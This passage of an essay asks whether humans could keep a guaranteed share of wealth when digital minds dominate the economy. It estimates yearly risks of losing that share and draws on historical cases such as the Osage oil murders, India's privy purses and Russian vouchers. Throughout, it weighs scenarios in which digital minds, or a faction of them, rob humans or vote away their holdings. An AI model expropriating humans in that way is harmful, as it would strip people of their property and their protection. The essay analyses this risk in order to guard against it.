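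Assadi's plan also involves designing AIs to have goodwill, in this case toward the companies that train them. If AIs owned their wages, companies could recover the cost of training them only by building AIs that wanted to repay it. He sees this as a useful incentive for companies to work out how to give AIs the right motives. But an AI could want to repay its maker without wanting to protect humanity's share, and a company would have little reason to pay for developing that second motive.

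### How long the share would last

Any yearly risk of losing the human share adds up over time. If the risk is 0.1% a year, someone who lives another 80 years has a 92% chance of never seeing the loss, but the chance that humans keep their share for 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. For a 90% chance of keeping it for a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million. A risk of 0.1% a year is therefore modest for people with ordinary lifespans, but very serious for anyone who hopes to use the windfall to live for millions of years.

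If digital minds run on fast hardware, the risk may also be better measured per year that they experience than per calendar year. If they think 1,000 times faster than humans and the risk is 0.1% per experienced year, humans have a 37% chance of keeping their share for a single calendar year. For a 90% chance over 80 calendar years, the risk would have to be below about one in 760,000 per experienced year. At a million times human speed, which Shulman and Bostrom consider possible, digital minds would experience a thousand years of politics in less than nine hours.

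Some risks would develop at this faster pace and others wouldn't. Digital minds could argue, form parties and abandon old loyalties as fast as they could think. Building weapons and moving machinery would take longer, because faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes to the same degree. Requiring a fixed number of calendar years before any change to humans' share could give them some protection, because they would have time to notice a threat. But the delay would feel like thousands of years to fast digital minds, and they might resent it.

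According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), news that an aggressor had conquered a galaxy might take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies. A government can't deter crimes by punishing them if it learns of them that late, so any protection would have to travel with the settlers. Humans who kept their property close to home would have less to fear from such delays, but they would also be closer to the minds able to attack them.

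These calculations don't show what the yearly risk would be, and a constant risk is the pessimistic case. If the arrangement is equally likely to be stable, with no risk, or unstable, with a risk of 0.2% a year, the average risk starts at 0.1%, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 57%, compared with 37% for a constant 0.1% risk. The risk could also fall as institutions prove reliable and digital minds get used to sharing. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, humans have an 82% chance of keeping their share forever.

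## Historical cases of wealth without power

Any figure for the yearly risk of losing the human share is a guess, but many groups have owned something valuable without being strong enough to defend it. The table compares six of them.

| Group | How rich | How weak | What protected its holdings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osages, 1920s | Nearly 20 times the average American income | 2,229 people on the tribal roll, many barred from managing their own money | A federal trust | Fraud and dozens of murders, but the mineral rights survived |
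| Indian princes, 1950–71 | From modest pensions to vast fortunes | A few hundred families among 500 million people | The constitution | Parliament ended the payments |
| Native American landowners, 1887–1934 | 138 million acres but little cash | Little say in the law | Treaties and a temporary ban on sale | 48 million acres left |
| Russian voucher holders, 1992–94 | An equal claim on state companies | Poor and badly informed | Almost nothing | A few owners came to dominate industry |
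| British landed families since 1880 | Most of the country's great fortunes | Outvoted, and later outranked by industrialists | Ordinary property law | Wealth fell for decades, then partly recovered |
| Monaco and Liechtenstein | Among the highest incomes in the world | Unable to resist their neighbours | Treaties and custom | They stayed rich but gave up some tax privileges |

### The Osages

The Osages, a Native American nation, come closest to combining great wealth with low standing. In the 1870s they sold their land in Kansas and moved to hilly country in what is now Oklahoma. *The Osage in Historic Newspapers* (Balkansky, 2021) quotes a chief who favoured the hills because white settlers wouldn't want them. Prospectors later found one of the world's largest oil fields under the hills.

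In 1906 Congress divided the surface of the Osage reservation among the 2,229 people on the tribal roll. Each person got 657 acres, according to the Osage Nation. Chief James Bigheart and other leaders had insisted on keeping the minerals in common, so everyone on the roll also received a "headright", an equal share of the mineral income. The federal government collected this income in trust and paid it out every quarter.

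*Facts About Oklahoma Indians* (Chemawa American, 1920) reported payments of over $7,000 per Osage in the past year. *How Marriage and Murder Were Used to Steal Osage Oil Riches* (Schilling, 2023) reports that oil leases were bringing in more than $30 million a year by 1923. That was about $13,500 per headright, while the average American's income was roughly $700. The Osages together received about 0.035% of American output, three to four times the share that policy C leaves to humans.

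Wealth did not bring the Osages respect. Balkansky found about 174 newspaper articles that used the phrase "Lo, the Rich Indian", a joke based on Alexander Pope's line about the poor Indian. Many Osages were not free to spend their money. The Interior Department decided who deserved a "certificate of competency", and under a 1921 act of Congress, adults without one received $1,000 a quarter. If a court had appointed a guardian for them, usually a white lawyer or businessman, the guardian received their whole income.

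On guardianship, the text of this law covers only payments to guardians whom courts appointed under other rules. It does not require Osages to prove their competence or accept a guardian, though popular accounts often say it did. The law also made all Osages American citizens. Another law from the same day let officials lift restrictions on land belonging to the Quapaw, a neighbouring tribe, once they found the owner to be "as competent as the average white man".

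In 1925 the average headright paid $3,350 a quarter. Schilling reports that restricted Osages got $1,000 of it and their guardians pocketed the rest. The Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror*, a fact sheet, describes how some wards had to borrow from their guardians to live and then surrender assets worth far more than the debt. The Indian Rights Association, a campaign group, estimated in 1924 that guardians had stolen at least $8 million. The government charged two dozen guardians with corruption, and all settled.

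The $8 million stolen from the Osages was roughly a quarter of their income in 1923 alone. Even after the theft, the average Osage was far richer than the average American. The early 1920s were among the worst years in the Osage Nation's history, but they would count as a triumph if judged only by how rich the Osages were.

An outsider who wanted a headright generally had to inherit it. A man in Missouri wrote to the Osage Agency asking for a wife and offering a commission of $25 for every $5,000 she was worth. William Hale, a rancher whom many Osages trusted, plotted with his nephew Ernest Burkhart to collect the headrights of the family of Burkhart's wife, Mollie. The conspirators had her sister Anna Brown shot in 1921 and blew up the house of another sister, Rita Smith, in 1923. Burkhart was poisoning Mollie when federal agents solved the case.

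Four men eventually went to prison. The American Bar Association gives the FBI's official count as 24 murders but adds that some evidence points to hundreds. Schilling reports that the Osage Nation estimates about 60, or one in 37 of the people on the original roll. Eight of one guardian's eleven wards died.

The United States as a whole had nothing to gain from the Osage killings. A few people profited in one county, where sheriffs, doctors, coroners and jurors either took part or looked away. A small faction among digital minds could have the same incentive to rob humans, even if most digital minds wished them well. The Osages hired private detectives and appealed to Washington. They could do this because there was a stronger government above the local one.

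Congress changed the rules in *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925). Guardians now needed the Interior Secretary's approval, and had to return whatever they held above $4,000 a year for each adult. The act barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting from the victim, but this rule was weak because the county's juries rarely convicted anyone. Another rule allowed only heirs of Indian descent to inherit from Osages who were at least half Indian, which removed many outsiders' motive for murder without requiring proof of a crime. But it exempted existing spouses, including Ernest Burkhart.

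The federal trustee caused losses too. In 2011 the government settled the tribe's claims over its handling of the trust for $380 million. Individual owners kept suing, and Frizzell (2015) ruled in *Fletcher v. United States* that they were entitled to see the accounts. An appeals court later revived their claim that the accounts showed mismanagement (*Fletcher v. United States*, 2022).

The Osage's oil wealth eventually declined. A later House report, *Affairs of the Osage Indians of Oklahoma*, describes a steep fall in quarterly income as oil output and prices dropped. The Osage Nation's *HPP History/Production Information* page lists a payment of $6,230 for September 2026. Four payments of that size would total about $25,000 a year, roughly a third of the average American income. A headright was a fixed share of one oil field, and the rest of the economy outgrew it. Policy C avoids this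 problem only if humans own a share of everything and someone keeps adjusting their holdings as new industries appear.

### The Indian princes

When India became independent in 1947, hundreds of princes still ruled about two fifths of the subcontinent. Those within India handed over their states in return for annual payments called privy purses. Article 291 of the constitution guaranteed the payments, which were tax-free and equal to about a quarter of the princes' earlier income, according to an editorial note on the legal database Indian Kanoon.

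By 1970 the purses took up only about 0.1% of central government spending. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi tried to abolish them that year, but her amendment narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes by decree, and the Supreme Court overruled him. In 1971 Gandhi's party won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house, and in December Parliament passed *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, which deleted the constitutional guarantee of the purses. One former ruler challenged the act, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993).

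India's constitution protected the princes from a decree and from a bare majority, but not from a large majority that opposed them, even though the payments cost little. In its statement of reasons to Parliament, the government objected to privileges "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". Digital voters could say the same of humans who own a ten-thousandth of everything and do no work.

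Most princes kept much of their private property, though land reform and taxes reduced it. Some turned their palaces into hotels, and several won seats in Parliament. Their special payments ended within 22 years, but the property they held under the same law as everyone else lasted longer. This is a reason for humans to hold ordinary titles and shares, of the kind digital minds also hold, rather than a grant that only humans receive. The disadvantage is that nothing tops up ordinary property when humans' share of the economy falls.

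### Native American land after 1887

The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the U.S. government to break up reservations that tribes held in common. Each head of a family typically got 160 acres, which the government held in trust for 25 years so that nobody could buy or tax it. Officials declared the remaining land "surplus" and opened it to settlers.

Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped dividing reservations into individual allotments. In *The Legacy of Allotment* (1995), the legal scholar Judith Royster attributes about 60 million acres of the loss to surplus land, the reservation land left over after allotment. Native owners lost about 27 million more acres, two thirds of the land allotted to individuals, after the restrictions on selling it ended. A 1906 law let officials end the federal trust on an allotment early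 if they judged the owner competent. Many of those owners sold because they were poor, or lost the land when they couldn't pay the property tax.

Assadi thinks that robbing one group makes every owner afraid. He considers the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s a damaging mistake, partly because it taught other tribes to distrust American offers. Allotment is hard to reconcile with his view, because white Americans kept investing when the government disposed of Native land. They could tell from the racial line that they would not be next. Digital minds might draw a similar line between themselves and humans.

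### Russian vouchers

From October 1992, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, and many people needed cash more than shares. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised on the programme, calculated that at voucher prices, all of Russian industry was worth under $12 billion, or about $80 per citizen.

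A decade later, according to the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 business groups accounted for about two fifths of sales in the industries they studied. The sale of vouchers was only one cause of this concentration. In about three quarters of firms, managers and workers used a rule that let them buy 51% of the shares before the public could bid, and managers often gained control of the workers' shares. In 1995 the government also pledged stakes in major oil and metal companies as collateral for bank loans. When it failed to repay, the banks auctioned the stakes, mostly to themselves.

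If *G* were large enough to make people under C rich, fewer of them would sell to pay for food. But they might be even worse informed than the Russians were. A Russian in 1992 could at least visit the factory, whereas few people could judge the value of an asteroid mine that digital minds designed and managed.

### Groups that kept their wealth

British landed families lost their rank and power without a revolution. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that until about 1880 more than half of Britain's richest men were landowners. Cheap American grain then drove down farm rents, while fortunes from industry and finance grew. In 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. It also raised the top rate of death duty from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. An estate taxed in full at 80% on two successive deaths would shrink to 4% of its original value, though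 many families avoided much of the tax through gifts and trusts.

Britain's hereditary peers also lost wealth in absolute terms, even though the economy was growing. Matthew Bond and Julien Morton studied the probate records of peers who died between 1858 and 2018 and found a long decline in the twentieth century, then a recovery from the 1980s, though these records miss some wealth held in trusts. Families that kept their land eventually did well in absolute terms. English farmland cost roughly £50 an acre in the 1870s, or about £6,000 in today's money, and now sells for around £8,000. British income per person has grown about sixfold over the same period, so an estate kept intact since then is worth somewhat more than before but much less relative to the average income.

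Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. This is a mild outcome for a group that lost control of the state, but it is not the steady rise in absolute wealth expected under C. Voters took much of the aristocracy's wealth by legal means while making the country richer.

Microstates have done better. Monaco produces about $10 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of world output, the same fraction that C gives humans. It has fewer than 40,000 residents, so that is more than $250,000 each. Monaco could never have won a war with France, but France got its way without one. In a dispute over taxes in 1962, Charles de Gaulle put customs posts on the border, and the following year Monaco agreed that most French citizens living there would pay French income tax. Liechtenstein gave way in a similar dispute. In February 2008 news broke that German intelligence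 had bought client records stolen from a bank owned by the princely family, and a year later Liechtenstein accepted international standards for sharing tax information.

Both countries gave up privileges that cost their neighbours tax revenue, and both remained rich. But they also sell goods and services that outsiders want. Monaco's shops and banks depend on customers from larger countries, whereas humans under C may have little that digital minds want.

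Kuwait was rich and weak too, and Iraq conquered it within two days in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out seven months later, partly because other states opposed changing borders by force and did not want Iraq to control more oil. The humans under policy C would need a similar group of strong outsiders with their own reasons to intervene.

### How far the cases apply

Six cases are too few to estimate a yearly risk, and the choice of cases affects the impression they give. Monaco and Liechtenstein are encouraging examples because they survived, but many other small states did not. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 small states in 1789, and only 39 German states remained in 1815, although many of the princes who lost their territories kept their private estates. A different list might have included Uganda's Asian minority, who ran much of the country's business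 until Idi Amin gave them 90 days to leave in 1972. The prospect of economic damage did not deter him, and the damage that followed was severe.

All of these groups also faced other humans, rather than opponents who thought a thousand times faster than they did. Osage leaders could bargain in Congress and hire lawyers as able as their opponents'. British aristocrats joined company boards and married heiresses, and Indian princes ran for office.

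Barney McBride, a white oilman who sympathized with the Osages, went to Washington in 1922 to seek help for them and was murdered the day after he arrived. Digital minds may have more goodwill toward humans than Oklahomans had toward the Osages, if engineers succeed in building it in, or they may have none, and we can't tell which from the historical record.

Assadi's survey also includes Tasmania, where the gap in technology was much wider than in the other cases. British colonists there found no authority to negotiate with, killed much of the native population in a short war, and removed the survivors. He considers this the most plausible example of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out, and infers that sudden contact between very unequal societies is the most dangerous kind. One case cannot establish that, but it suggests that the other cases understate the danger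 of large gaps in ability.

### Shares that nobody can sell

In 2026 a critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue, in which people buy up each other's claims on galaxies, proposed making the claims inalienable. Owners would not be able to sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. The critic cited Russian vouchers as a warning and pension rights, which Americans mostly can't sell, as a precedent.

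The Osages provide an unusually good test because the same people received two kinds of property in the same year. They could sell much of their surface land once officials found them competent, and most of it now belongs to others. They could not divide the minerals or sell them separately. More than a century later, according to Clary, about a quarter of headrights belong to owners with no ties to the Osage Nation. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (2024) lists the Catholic Diocese of Tulsa and the Oklahoma Historical Society among these owners. Gorsuch (2013), in *Fletcher v. United States*, notes that some Osages sold headrights or gave them away, contrary to the common claim that nobody could, and that Congress responded with tighter limits.

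Restricting the sale of headrights therefore helped the Osages keep their wealth. It also led greedy people to turn to marriage, guardianship and murder, the remaining ways to get a headright. A ban on sale is dangerous if heirs or managers can still profit from an owner's death or incapacity. Having each human's share return to a common fund at death could avoid part of this danger.

Such a fund would also solve an inheritance problem. After Congress extended the trusts on Native land indefinitely in 1934, heirs became co-owners as owners died. If every owner has three heirs, one plot has 81 owners after four generations. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. Each year the plot earned $1,080 and cost the government an estimated $17,560 to administer.

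Land that owners can't freely sell is also harder to borrow against and to combine into larger farms. The economists Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck (1992) estimated that the value of farm output per acre was 30–40% lower on individual trust land, and 85–90% lower on tribal trust land, than on land that owners held outright on the same reservations. Differences in soil may explain part of this, because buyers picked the best plots. If a ban on sale made the human share a third less productive, humans would need 15,000-fold growth to break even under C instead of 10,000-fold. That is a small loss in exchange for security if the economy grows a millionfold, but a serious one if *G* is close to the break-even point.

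The British aristocracy used strict settlements to pass estates intact to the next generation. Each heir could live off the estate but not sell it. When rents collapsed in the late nineteenth century, many heirs were left with land they could neither sell nor afford to improve. The Settled Land Act of 1882 let them sell, provided the proceeds stayed in trust. This rule suits the human share better than a ban on selling particular galaxies or mines, because people could exchange one asset for another at a fair price but could not spend the capital or sign it away.

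A ban on selling assets doesn't protect owners from the people who manage those assets. In Czechoslovakia's voucher programme of 1992, citizens couldn't sell their vouchers, but they could entrust them to investment funds, which collected over 70% of the voucher points. Some fund managers then stripped assets from the companies they controlled. Guardians appointed to manage Osage people's money had earlier taken their wards' cash in much the same way. Humans who owned an inalienable share and relied on digital minds to run it would face a similar risk.

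Inalienable property has worked best where the owners decide whether to keep the restriction. In 1971 Congress gave Alaska's Native peoples 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion through companies whose shares they could not sell for 20 years. Before that period ended, Congress changed the law so that the ban would continue unless a company's shareholders voted to lift it, and hardly any have. The original law gave shares only to people alive when it passed, so shareholders of several companies later voted to issue shares to those born afterwards. The Osages had the same problem, and Frizzell notes that most people of Osage ancestry today own no headright.

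Alaska's oil dividend has no closed roll of recipients. Since 1982 the state has made a yearly payment to its residents, including children, and they cannot sell the right to future payments because it depends on living there. This would suit a human share that has to provide for people not yet born. But residents can still lose income if the government reduces the payments. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he was entitled to do so.
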